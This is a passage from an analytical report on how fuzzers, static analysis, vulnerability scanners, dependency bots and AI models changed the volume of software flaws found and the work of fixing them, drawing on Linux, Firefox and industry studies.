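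Tetsuo Handa, who writes fixes for syzbot reports and often gets no answer from maintainers, objected that an unfixed minor bug can hide a serious one (Handa (2026), in *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes*). If a fuzzer keeps crashing at the same point, it can't test the code beyond that point. The OSS-Fuzz data support him. Ding and Le Goues found that 11 percent of the bugs the service checked for this problem were blocking further fuzzing. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix those bugs, compared with 4 days for others.

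Ranking bugs by apparent danger can also miss serious ones. *SyzScope* (2021) re-examined syzbot bugs that had looked low-risk and found that many could do much more damage than their first symptom suggested. The researchers reported six high-risk bugs that were still open and heard nothing back about four of them, which they blamed on a "serious lack of resources." Tso is probably right that most of the reports he sees can wait, but someone has to spend time finding the exceptions, and he says he is too busy to look for them.

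### Why OSS-Fuzz got faster fixes

The two services come from the same company and use the same basic method, so their differences offer some clues about when finding bugs cheaply leads to fixing them.

| | OSS-Fuzz | syzbot on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| How code gets included | Projects join and write fuzz targets | Google fuzzes the whole kernel |
| Who gets the report | Project members, privately at first | Public mailing lists |
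| Reproducibility | 87% of reported bugs fail reliably | 73% of fixed bugs had a reproducer |
| Median time to fix | 5.3 days | 35 days |

A reproducer is an input or short program that triggers the failure on demand. In Ding and Le Goues' data, developers left 12 percent of reliably reproducible bugs unfixed, compared with 86 percent of flaky bugs, which appear only some of the time. The gap is partly due to flaky reports that aren't real flaws, but a developer who can't trigger a bug also has trouble finding its cause and checking whether a patch worked. Kernel bugs are often hard to reproduce because they depend on the exact timing of events on several processors.

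Ownership probably also matters. An OSS-Fuzz report reaches people who chose to join and know the code. Google also offered rewards to projects for integrating with the service, which would have attracted projects willing to do the work, although the rewards didn't cover repairs. In the kernel, the median time to fix ranges from 6 days in one subsystem to 212 in another, and Bai and colleagues say the faster subsystems tend to have a single responsive maintainer or self-contained fixes.

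Disclosure deadlines seem less important. Half of the OSS-Fuzz fixes came within about five days, long before the 90-day limit. Syzbot's reports are public from the start, which ought to put more pressure on maintainers.

Linux is also harder to fix than most OSS-Fuzz projects. A kernel patch has to respect rules about locking and memory that nobody has fully written down, and a mistake can stop the machine from starting. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Ding and Le Goues cite an earlier study in which the median fix for a syzbot bug took 38 days in Linux and under 20 in the BSD operating systems, whose kernels are also complex but received far fewer reports. *Empirical Notes on the Interaction Between Continuous Kernel Fuzzing and Development* (2019) tested whether bug type, code review or extra testing could account for fixing times in Linux, and found no solid statistical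 explanation.

In Anthropic's early results, the companies that searched their own code and patched flaws quickly resemble OSS-Fuzz projects, while the volunteers who received unsolicited reports are more like the kernel maintainers.

### What happened to the people who found bugs by hand

No one seems to have surveyed the researchers who were finding memory errors by hand before AFL, so it isn't known how many left the field, moved to harder flaws or started building fuzzers. The indirect evidence suggests the most skilled still had plenty of work.

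Some of the work was in turning flaws into working attacks. Pesoli and colleagues point out that it takes much more work to get from a crash to a reliable attack on a well-defended phone or browser. Fuzzing made crashes easier to find, but the price of complete attacks kept rising as software makers improved their defenses. In 2024, one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a previously unknown way into an iPhone. Bug bounties grew too, and Google's programs paid a record $17 million or more in 2025, up over 40 percent in a year. By then researchers were also using AI, so the increase can't all be attributed to fuzzing. High prices also don't show how many people earned them. A few specialists could have done very well while many ordinary bug hunters gave up.

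Other researchers built and improved the fuzzers. Zalewski was a well-known bug hunter before he wrote AFL. Academics also worked on discovery, which is the largest category among the 140 research projects and systems that Bai and colleagues reviewed. Google advertised fuzzing internships in 2020, which would have made little sense ten years earlier.

These jobs lasted because fuzzers need a lot of help. People have traditionally had to describe system calls by hand before syzkaller could test the relevant part of the kernel well. *SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, 2024) traced 559 bugs and found that they had been out of syzbot's reach for an average of 331 days. In 2025 the syzbot team was still rewriting its descriptions of KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and had only recently added support for kernel code written in Rust.

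This is an example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. But it probably involved few people, because one good harness can run for years. And language models can now write system-call descriptions that used to require an expert, so AI is taking over some of the work that fuzzing created.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Researchers who could no longer compete with fuzzers at finding simple memory errors could move to flaws that don't cause an easily detected crash, such as authorization mistakes, flawed business logic or long chains of small defects. AI models search for these too, so a researcher displaced in 2026 has fewer kinds of flaw to move to than one displaced in 2016, and has to rely more on judging impact or designing safer systems.

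AI has also found many bugs that fuzzing missed. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) counted fixes to Linux kernel code that was more than 180 days old. They rose from an average of 2,281 a quarter in the year to September 2025 to 8,183 between July and September 2026. Fixes rose 4.5-fold in the core of the kernel, which people had fuzzed and reviewed most heavily, compared with 3.4-fold in drivers. Not all of these fixes concern security or came from AI. Even so, developers made more fixes to old code in those three months than they had made for syzbot bugs in more than eight years. Kernel maintainers could work through the bugs from fuzzing slowly, but they may not be able to keep up with this rate.

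AI differs most from fuzzing in repair. Fuzzers never wrote patches, and *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) notes that syzbot shows developers a bug's symptoms but not its cause. AI models can propose a cause and a fix. Nogikh and colleagues planned to test AI-written patches on syzbot bugs during 2026. By November, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, was crediting AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. The article singles out BPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel, where AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. In Bai and colleagues' data, BPF had been the slowest major subsystem to get its bugs fixed.

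Someone still has to review those patches, but AI can change who does the work. Tso prefers Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews proposed kernel code, to syzbot because it reduces his workload. He acknowledges that it gives contributors more work, and he thinks they or their employers should be responsible for it.

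## What static analysis, scanners and dependency alerts did to security work

Long before Sashiko commented on Linux patches, companies had learned that whether a reported flaw got fixed depended on who received the report and when. They learned this from three kinds of tool that spread between about 2002 and 2020. Static analysis examines code for flaws without running it. Vulnerability scanners check an organization's machines for publicly known flaws. Dependency alerts warn developers when a library their program uses is out of date or has a known flaw.

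### Customers with too many bugs

A static analysis tool checks code against rules programmers are supposed to follow. For example, code that locks a shared resource must unlock it afterward, so the tool follows the paths through the program and reports any that lock without unlocking. A group of academics began selling such a tool in 2002 through their company, Coverity. By mid-2011, Coverity had more than 1,100 customers and 100,000 users, according to a company presentation by Chou (2011).

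*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes how customers responded to the findings of Coverity's static analysis tool. Bessey and colleagues built and sold the tool, so they had good reason to report enthusiasm, which makes their accounts of indifference more credible. To win a customer, Coverity's staff would run the tool on millions of lines of code in the morning and present the results that afternoon. On many of these visits, they pointed out a serious memory error in important code, and the customer answered, "So?" The customer explained that the program would crash and somebody would call.

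As a rough rule, companies fixed their existing bugs if they had fewer than about 1,000. If they had more, they recorded the existing bugs and fixed only new ones. Many companies arrived at this policy independently, and Bessey and colleagues consider it more rational than it seems, because a long list of bugs usually comes from a large body of old code, and changing code that has worked for years can break it.

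Under this policy, finding more errors could be unwelcome. At one company, the tool found about 2,400 errors and developers fixed about 1,200. A newer version then found 3,600. The manager was furious, both because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and because the old version had missed so much. Some customers stopped upgrading. Coverity limited what its tool found to what customers could absorb. It tried to keep the set of reported bugs from changing by more than 5 percent per release, which meant giving up whole classes of analysis technique. For many years it also left out checks for errors in how parallel parts of a program interact, because many customers couldn't follow the explanations.

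Customers also ignored the tool if more than about 30 percent of its reports were false alarms, and they often called a report false because they didn't understand it. *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) found similar problems in interviews with 20 developers. All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but 19 said the results often didn't explain what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead. Fourteen complained about how the tools presented their output, and most wanted the tool to suggest a fix. The sample was small, and 16 of the 20 worked at one large company, but *Why Can't Johnny Fix Vulnerabilities* (Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2020) also found developers struggling with security tools and abandoning them.

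Some developers did fix the bugs that scanners found. The US government paid Coverity to scan open-source software from 2006 to 2009, and Maxwell, who presented the results for the company, counted more than 15,000 fixed bugs in over 300 projects. That is an average of about 50 per project, which is manageable.

### Google changes who does the fixing

Google's early results were also poor. From 2006, it ran FindBugs, a free tool for the Java language, over its whole codebase every night and put the results on a dashboard. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that few engineers looked at the dashboard. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a special week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16 percent of those reviewed. Many of the unfixed warnings pointed to real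 bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

Google next posted the warnings as comments during code review, when a colleague checks a proposed change before it enters the codebase. This failed too, because false alarms made developers distrust the tool, and developers could each configure it differently, so they saw different warnings. Google dropped the tool in 2011.

In the approach that worked, the people who built the tools did much of the repair themselves. Before turning on a new check, they ran it over the entire codebase, generated a fix for every flaw it found, and sent each team the changes to its own code for approval. Once every flaw was fixed, they made the check a compiler error, so code with that flaw would no longer build. When Google surveyed developers who had received these fixes, 57 percent were happy to get them, 41 percent were neutral and 2 percent complained of busywork.

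Checks that can't meet this standard still appear as comments during code review, but Google switches one off if developers mark it as not useful more than about 10 percent of the time. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" on more than 5,000 comments a day and "Not useful" on about 250. Most of the checks are simple and catch ordinary coding mistakes, which are easier to repair automatically than a flaw in a system's rules for whom to trust.

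### The same analysis at two different times

Facebook came closest to testing the effect of timing alone. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano and colleagues (2019) describe how the company introduced Infer, a static analysis tool they had helped build. At first, Infer ran every night on the Android app's code. The team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team believed that fewer than a fifth of the reports were false alarms.

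The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and developers fixed over 70 percent of what it reported, even though the analysis and the false-alarm rate hadn't changed. An earlier Facebook post gives the fix rate as around 80 percent.

Developers offered two explanations. The first was that handling an unrelated bug report means putting aside their current problem and recalling another piece of code, whereas during code review they are already thinking about the relevant code. The second was that it is hard to find the right person to fix an old bug, because whoever wrote the code may have left the company and the developer who gets the report may never have worked on that part of the program. A comment on a new change nearly always reaches the person who wrote it.

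The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two sets of findings came from different code. Serious bugs in old code have often already caused trouble and been fixed, and those that remain tend to matter less. Google's survey supports this. Developers considered 74 percent of the issues flagged while they were building new code to be real problems, but only 21 percent of those flagged in code already in use. So some of the jump from almost zero to 70 percent probably came from more important findings rather than better timing. The nightly test was also very small.

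Most of what Infer reports would cause a crash or a slowdown. Facebook's other tool, Zoncolan, looks for security and privacy flaws by tracing data that an attacker could control, such as text typed into a form, to sensitive parts of the website's code. It can analyze more than 100 million lines in under 30 minutes, and Facebook divides its warnings by reliability:

- For the most reliable types of warning, Zoncolan comments directly on the developer's change and explains how an attacker could use the flaw.
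- Less certain warnings go to a security engineer on call, who can block the change and help rewrite the code.
- Everything else goes on a master list, which security engineers search when they review a project.

If a warning on the list is real, the security engineer opens a task for the product team and explains how to fix the flaw. If the warning is false, the engineer sends it to Zoncolan's developers, who refine the tool.

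In six months, this process caught 211 severe flaws during code review and 122 through the master list. Evidently, a list can work when someone is assigned to read it. Staff acted on close to 80 percent of Zoncolan's reports, but for a listed flaw that could mean only opening a task, which might wait a long time. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) says an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting and can spend hours on one that turns out to be noise.

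### One open flaw in ten

Static analysis is mostly for people who write software, while vulnerability scanners are for people who run it. A scanner typically identifies the programs and versions on each machine and looks them up in a catalogue of known flaws. The software's maker has usually published a fix already, so the remaining work is testing and installing it.

Rules helped scanners spread. For example, the payment card industry's security standard requires many businesses that take card payments to scan their systems at least every three months. Rules like this give companies a regular supply of findings, including some they would never have paid to look for.

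Official guidance also helped make handling these findings a job. NIST, the US standards agency, issued recommendations in *Creating a Patch and Vulnerability Management Program* (Mell, Bergeron and Henning, 2005). Its February 2006 bulletin, *Creating a Program to Manage Security Patches and Vulnerabilities*, told federal agencies to set up a "patch and vulnerability group" to identify and distribute patches and act as the central point for remediation. About 14 new flaws were appearing each day at the time, and NIST warned that even a small organization with one server could expect to spend considerable time on patches. VulnCheck's count for 2026 up to mid-November averages about 316 a day.

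Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 3* (2019) provides the best early evidence on what companies did with scanner findings. Kenna Security, which sold software for ranking flaws, commissioned the study and supplied data on about 300 of its own customers. A typical company closed about one in ten of its open flaws each month. Companies took 100 days to close half of the flaws in their systems and 392 days to close three-quarters. They did better on flaws with existing attack code, but the backlog of those flaws was still growing at about half of the companies. It was steady at a sixth and shrinking at a third.

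Large and small companies alike closed about one in ten of their open flaws each month, so a company with ten times as many flaws closed roughly ten times as many. Small companies were somewhat faster. Those with up to 500 employees took 70 days to close half of the flaws that had no known attack code, while those with over 5,000 took 117. Cyentia Institute attributes this to the complexity of large computer systems. Kenna Security (2019) said when it announced the results that bigger companies "aren't necessarily better at patching security holes." GRC Outlook reports that a later volume in the series put the monthly share at about 15 percent, again regardless of size.

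The one-in-ten figure is a rough average, and individual companies can differ a lot from it. The study's statistical model explains 93 percent of the variation in how many flaws companies closed, but its chart runs from tens of open flaws to millions. On that scale, a company that closes 5 percent a month and one that closes 20 percent both look close to average. The 50 or so best performers closed nearly one in four, though Cyentia had picked them partly for their speed.

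If AI triples the flaws a company finds, the company will close three times as many only if its capacity to fix them can grow. If 100 flaws arrive each month and the company closes a tenth of its open flaws each month, the backlog settles at 1,000, where closures equal arrivals. If arrivals rise to 300 and the company still closes a tenth, the backlog settles at 3,000 and the company closes 300 a month. But if it can close only 100 a month, as in Faghani's queue, the backlog keeps growing by 200 a month. The Cyentia data fit either outcome, because they compare different companies rather than the same company before and after a surge. A company with ten times the flaws usually also has more machines and IT staff.

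The data also don't measure how many hours anyone worked. The companies had over 2 billion flaws between them when the public catalogue had somewhat more than 100,000 entries, so the study must count a flaw once for each affected machine. If 5,000 laptops lack one browser update, a single automatic installation closes 5,000 flaws. Fixing one old server that nobody dares to restart could take longer than updating all the laptops.

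This helps explain the large differences between products. Companies closed half of the flaws in Microsoft products within 37 days, but needed 578 days for IBM's. Cyentia attributes such gaps largely to scheduled releases and automatic distribution. Severity ratings made little difference, and flaws with the highest score were among the slowest to be fixed. Evidence about attacks mattered more, as companies closed half of the flaws with known attack code in 63 days, compared with 111 for the others. That result suited Kenna's business, since it sold that kind of information. Its customers had also already paid for help with priorities, and companies without that help may well have done worse.

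### When the fix comes with the finding

Most programs use dozens of other people's libraries, and each new version of a library may fix a flaw or break something. The tool Greenkeeper automated much of the updating for JavaScript projects. When a new version of a library appeared, Greenkeeper opened a pull request, a proposed change that developers can accept ("merge") or reject. Many projects also ran their tests automatically on every pull request, so developers could quickly see whether the update broke anything obvious.

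*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 7,470 GitHub projects. Projects that used Greenkeeper, which opens automated pull requests, upgraded their libraries 1.6 times as often as projects with no such tool. Projects that only displayed a badge, which turned red when a library was out of date, upgraded 1.4 times as often.

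These figures probably overstate what the tools achieved. Developers who install an update tool are likely to care more about updates already, and the Greenkeeper projects were about twice as popular as those without a tool. Projects with a badge did almost as well, even though a badge doesn't update anything. The average time between updates is better evidence for automation, at 85 days with Greenkeeper, 113 with a badge and 114 with neither.

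Developers merged only 32 percent of Greenkeeper's pull requests, whereas an earlier study had found that developers merge 80 percent of typical pull requests within three days. The Greenkeeper projects had 136,459 upgrades and 22,063 downgrades. Developers often downgraded because the new version had broken something, typically two or three days after the upgrade.

The 62 developers who answered a survey said they worried most about updates breaking their programs, understanding what a change would do, and the effort of adapting their code. They worried least about checking for new versions, which was the part Greenkeeper had fully automated. Their caution was reasonable, since about a quarter of the updates failed the project's tests, and tests often miss problems. Some also complained about the number of pull requests. A library's author might publish several versions within minutes to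 correct small mistakes, and every project using the library would get a pull request for each one.

GitHub bought a similar tool, Dependabot, in 2019 and built it into the site for free. Its security updates are more selective than Greenkeeper's, because they respond to known flaws and move the project only to the lowest version without the flaw. GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* (2019) says the company would otherwise have needed a team of engineers working full time on updates. But many projects would never have made those updates by hand, so not all of that time was saved. Someone also had to review each pull request. If that took five minutes on average, reviewing a million merged requests would take about 83,000 hours, or 52 people working full time for a year, not counting the ones developers rejected.

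Toolmakers eventually began to limit how many findings they showed users at once. When Greenkeeper closed in 2020, it directed users to a competitor, Snyk, and noted that Snyk limited how many pull requests could be open at once "to avoid being too noisy" (Greenkeeper, 2020). Coverity had made much the same compromise a decade earlier.

### What turned findings into fixes

| Tool | How findings arrived | What people did |
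|---|---|---|
| Infer, Facebook | Nightly run, assigned by hand | Fixed almost none |
| FindBugs, Google | Existing warnings, reviewed in a special week | Fixed 16% of those reviewed |
| Infer, Facebook | Comments during code review | Fixed over 70% |
| Zoncolan, Facebook | Comments, on-call engineer and master list | Acted on nearly 80% |
| Scanners, about 300 companies | Regular scans of machines in use | Closed about 10% of open flaws a month |
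| Greenkeeper | Pull request with the update ready | Merged 32% |

These percentages measure different things, and most of the bugs that Infer, FindBugs and Greenkeeper dealt with weren't security flaws. The Google and Facebook figures come from people who worked on the tools. Mirhosseini and Parnin, academics with no product to sell, reported one of the less favorable results.

The evidence suggests that people usually fixed automated findings that came early, were reliable and went to someone who could act on them. Other findings tended to pile up unless someone had the job of working through them. Google's first attempt to show findings during code review showed that good timing wasn't enough by itself. A ready-made fix wasn't enough either, because Greenkeeper's users still had to decide whether to trust it. Google's engineers accepted automatic fixes more readily, partly because the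 fixes were simple and came from colleagues who had tested them across the whole codebase.

How warnings are delivered also affects how many hours each fix takes. In Google's special week, engineers reviewed about six warnings for every bug they fixed. At the 70 percent fix rate of Facebook's code reviews, developers read about 1.4 warnings per fix. If reading a warning takes 15 minutes, each fix requires about 90 minutes of reading at Google and about 20 at Facebook. The repair is probably quicker during code review too, because the developer already has the code in mind. Better delivery can therefore increase the number of fixes while reducing the work in each one.

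Sending findings to developers also spreads the work across more people. *How AI Increases the Load on Security Teams* (2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, gives an old rule of thumb of one security professional for every hundred developers. If each developer's code produces two warnings a week and each warning takes 15 minutes to assess, the total is 50 hours a week. One security professional can't do that in a normal week, but it would take each developer only half an hour. The same amount of work will look like a shortage of security staff only if the security professional has to do it all.

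### Somebody to look after the list

Some new jobs did appear, many of them in building and running the tools. Coverity had a full-time team that worked only on making its product read the many nonstandard versions of C that customers used. Google and Facebook employed specialists to write checks and reduce false alarms. These teams were small compared with the number of developers they served. Volunteers elsewhere in Google also did much of the work there. By 2018, 162 people had contributed checks to the company's main tool for Java.

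Vulnerability management grew out of the lists of findings these tools produced. People in this job run the scans, remove duplicates, rank what is left, persuade IT staff to install patches and record the reasons for leaving some flaws unfixed. Much of this work exists because the person who receives a finding can't fix it. A security team usually can't restart the payroll server, and the IT staff who can may have other priorities. NIST now describes patching as preventive maintenance and "a cost of doing business", which suggests a permanent budget rather than temporary help during a surge.

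It's hard to say how many jobs these tools created, because official job counts don't separate vulnerability managers from other security analysts, and security employment grew in these years for many other reasons. The Cyentia results suggest that about half of companies were falling behind on the most dangerous flaws despite years of scanning, so extra findings didn't lead every company to hire enough people to fix them.

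AI can deliver findings in either way. A model that reviews each change as a developer writes it produces comments much like Infer's or Zoncolan's. A model that searches 20-year-old code produces something closer to Coverity's first report to a new customer, and many of the flaws found in 2026 came from this kind of search. Coverity's customers could reasonably leave old bugs alone when the likely result was an occasional crash. Ignoring them is riskier when attackers can search the same code, and Mozilla, for one, fixed old flaws in Firefox.

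Reporting findings early doesn't remove the need for human judgment. The post on the security vendor's blog describes two AI agents running the same model, one writing code and the other reviewing it. They disagreed about whether the code contained a vulnerability, and the human developer had to decide. The developer accepted the reviewer's suggestion because the change was easy to make before the code went in, but would have rejected the same issue as impossible to exploit if someone had reported it after release.

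## Do the flaws run out?

When Mozilla fixes a 20-year-old flaw in Firefox, nobody has to fix it again. If old software contains a limited number of flaws that AI can find, the extra work ends once people have dealt with them. In the earlier example of a team with 1,200 hidden flaws, the surge ended after 30 months and the company hired nobody. But if the number of flaws is practically unlimited, or developers add new ones as fast as others remove old ones, the extra work is permanent.

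Researchers were arguing about this two decades before AI models could search code well.

### Two studies of old code

Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, from 2004, questioned whether all the effort spent on finding flaws made software any safer. Publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and they can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Rescorla therefore reasoned that disclosing a flaw reduces the damage from break-ins only if

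p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

where p is the chance that an attacker would have found the same flaw independently. C_private is the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know about it, and C_public is the cost of attacks after publication. If the secret attacks cost a fifth as much as the public ones, p has to be above 83 percent.

The value of p depends on how many flaws a program has. If it has 50 and people eventually find most of them, somebody else would probably have found this one too. If it has 50,000, removing one changes almost nothing, and the next person to search will find a different one. In that case, the people who fix flaws would never see new ones arrive more slowly.

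Rescorla used a public vulnerability database to check whether people found fewer flaws in software as it aged. He examined one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and his regressions showed no statistically significant decline for any of the four. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He also pooled all the data, ignoring biases that he knew would exaggerate any decline. The resulting curve implies that people find about 22 percent of the remaining flaws each year. High-severity flaws declined slightly more slowly than the rest.

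These results don't show that the supply of flaws was endless. Each release had only 39 to 111 known flaws, so the tests could easily have missed a real decline. Rescorla also couldn't measure how hard people were searching, and he limited his argument mainly to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw. He thought research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied the same question in OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They took version 2.3, released in May 1998, as their baseline and collected the flaws reported over the next seven and a half years. They then searched the project's code history by hand to find when each flaw was introduced. Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62 percent) were in the baseline version. The old code didn't have a disproportionate share of the flaws, since at least 61 percent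 of the lines in the last version they studied hadn't changed since 1998.

People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models of how discovery slows down, and one fitted the data well enough to use. Under that model, people had found an estimated 67.6 percent of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. Discovery was slow, though, and the first half of the reported flaws took more than two and a half years to find.

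This is better evidence than Rescorla's, because Ozment and Schechter knew when each flaw had entered the code. But they studied a single, unusually careful project, and they couldn't measure search effort either. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) concluded from a decade of data that the rate of discovery depends much more on factors outside the software than on its quality. Reports about OpenBSD may have halved partly because fewer people were looking for flaws.

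The estimate of 42 also covers only the flaws that people would eventually have found with the methods of the time. Those methods missed OpenBSD's 27-year-old TCP flaw, which was in the code for most of the study period.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. The number of known flaws per line of code fell in both projects, although new code wasn't reliably less flawed than old code. They acknowledge that recent versions may look better than they are, because people haven't had time to find all the flaws in them. Their data included 1,630 known Firefox flaws, about 15 a month, whereas Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. The two counts define flaws slightly differently, but the earlier decline clearly didn't mean that Firefox was running out of them.

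### What more searching buys

A search can also stop being worthwhile long before the flaws run out. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers, then calculated what the fuzzers would have found if they had run faster. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, but each additional new bug found in a given time may require doubling the number of machines again.

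The reason is that some flaws are much harder to hit than others. If p_i is the chance that a random input triggers flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Suppose each input has a one in two chance of triggering the easiest flaw, and each later flaw is half as likely to be triggered as the one before. After about a million inputs, the fuzzer has found roughly 20 flaws. Running a thousand times as many inputs finds only about 10 more. Most searchers would stop well before that, and the people fixing the flaws would stop getting new reports even though many flaws remained.

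Böhme and Falk present this as an empirical law that depends on how the chances of finding each flaw are distributed, and it fails if all the flaws are equally hard to find. It also assumes a single fuzzer that never changes, but a different kind of tool can easily find some of the flaws that are hardest for that fuzzer. A fuzzer running a thousand inputs a second on one machine would take about 35 years to find a flaw that it hits once in 2^40 inputs, while a model that reads the code might find it on the first day.

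In one example Mozilla published, a web page containing a table with more than 65,535 rows could overflow a 16-bit field in Firefox. The test file is extremely small, but fuzzers had missed the flaw for years.

Each stronger model therefore probably finds many flaws at first and fewer as people repeat the search. Schneier expects AI to eliminate the obvious flaws first and leave subtle ones that take more computing to find. He says nobody knows how plentiful flaws are.

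A series of temporary surges could justify permanent jobs. The team in the earlier example receives 60 newly written flaws a month and can fix 90. If a better model arrived every year and exposed another 300 old flaws, the team would receive an average of 85 flaws a month and could just keep up. If each model exposed 400, the average would be 93, and the backlog would grow as long as new models kept coming.

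### Firefox, searched again and again

Firefox offers the best public record of AI repeatedly searching one mature program. In February 2026, an Anthropic model produced 112 reports in two weeks, 22 of them security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 high severity, according to PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*. Mythos Preview then found 271 more flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April.

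Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, this time counting those from every source. In early November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously undisclosed Firefox flaws (EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026)).

| 2026 | Search or release | Security flaws | Rated high |
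|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, two weeks | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | 180 (66%) |
| October | Firefox 159, all sources | 167 | 108 (65%) |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | Not reported |

The jump from 22 to 271 fits the idea that a stronger model starts a new curve. But the model accounts for only part of the increase, because between February and April Mozilla also built a much better system for running such searches and searched more of the code.

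The later figures are smaller, but they don't show that Firefox is running out of flaws. OpenAI's 81 came from a different model, and EconoTimes doesn't report how much searching it took. Some of those flaws may be in code written after April. Mozilla had presumably missed others during months of its own searches.

The October release is also hard to compare with April's. Firefox 150 fixed 316 bugs that Mozilla's own searches had found, nearly twice the 167 fixed in Firefox 159. But Firefox has been on a faster release cycle since September, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). If each release now covers half as much time, 167 fixes per release is about the same pace as 316 was in April.

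Comparing Firefox with other browsers doesn't help either. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counts 52 fixes in a Chrome update from the same week. Braun and Kerschbaumer point out that software makers don't have to publish identifiers for flaws they find themselves, so a shorter list may only mean that a company publishes less.

The share of flaws rated high severity has barely changed, at about two-thirds each time. If AI had already found most of the serious flaws, that share should have started to fall. But the rating is a crude measure, because Mozilla usually rates any flaw with certain kinds of memory error as high severity without checking whether an attack would work. The remaining flaws could therefore be getting harder to exploit without their ratings changing.

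Older search methods were still productive. In April, Mozilla fixed about 37 bugs found by fuzzing and other methods that didn't use the new AI system, which is more than the total it fixed in a typical month of 2025.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April, is nevertheless optimistic. Its central claim is that "the defects are finite". Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that people can discover and the model can't. It also hasn't seen the model find a flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Firefox's designers divided it into modules so that people could understand it, which Mozilla thinks limits how obscure its flaws can be.

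Any program has a finite number of flaws, so staffing needs depend on how many there are and how fast people find them. Mozilla's argument gives some reason to think that future models won't discover new kinds of flaw. But a model could find many more of the familiar kinds by searching more persistently, which is largely what happened in April. Two weeks after declaring the defects finite, Mozilla wrote that "we haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox."

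Other heavily searched projects also show no sign of running out of flaws, judging by the surge in fixes to old Linux kernel code and the load on curl's maintainers. But more people were searching both projects with better tools, so reports could have risen even if the supply of flaws was shrinking.

### How fast do developers add new flaws?

Even if people eventually fix the flaws in old code, developers will keep writing new code with flaws in it. AI lets them write more code, but estimates of how much more depend on what researchers count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI, and found that the number of proposed code changes per developer did double. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only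 30 percent.

The team that can fix 90 flaws a month can still keep up if new flaws rise by 30 percent, from 60 a month to 78. If they rise by 180 percent, to 168, it needs almost twice its current capacity. Code that never ships can't harm users, which is a reason to use the lower figure, but a single release may contain far more new code than it used to.

More code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more flaws. Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant link between the amount of code added or changed in an OpenBSD version and the number of flaws introduced, though they had only eight versions to study. One version with 420,000 new or changed lines introduced 14 known flaws, while another with 2.23 million introduced 4. The smaller update included encryption and key-management software, which probably attracted more scrutiny. A thousand AI-written lines in a login system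 could therefore create more security work than a hundred thousand in an internal report generator.

It's less clear whether AI writes code with more flaws per line. Schneier wrote in April that the custom programs people generate with AI are usually full of vulnerabilities, partly because the models write insecure code and partly because the users don't understand security. He thought the models were improving and that flaw-finding tools would help train them to write safer code. Some of these programs exist only briefly or run where outsiders can't examine them, so their flaws may never need fixing.

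He and colleagues found that developers didn't later undo a larger share of their changes, which is mildly reassuring. But people usually undo a change because it visibly breaks something, and security flaws can stay hidden much longer. In Shi and colleagues' data, half of the known flaws in Firefox lasted more than 308 days before a fix, and half of those in OpenBSD more than 477. A study would need to follow AI-written code for a year or two to judge its security.

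AI could also make flaws harder to find. Mozilla's optimism depends on people being able to understand Firefox's code. Mozilla warns in a footnote that heavy use of AI in development could produce programs people can't understand, with bugs that grow more complex at least as fast as discovery tools improve.

### Stopping flaws before release

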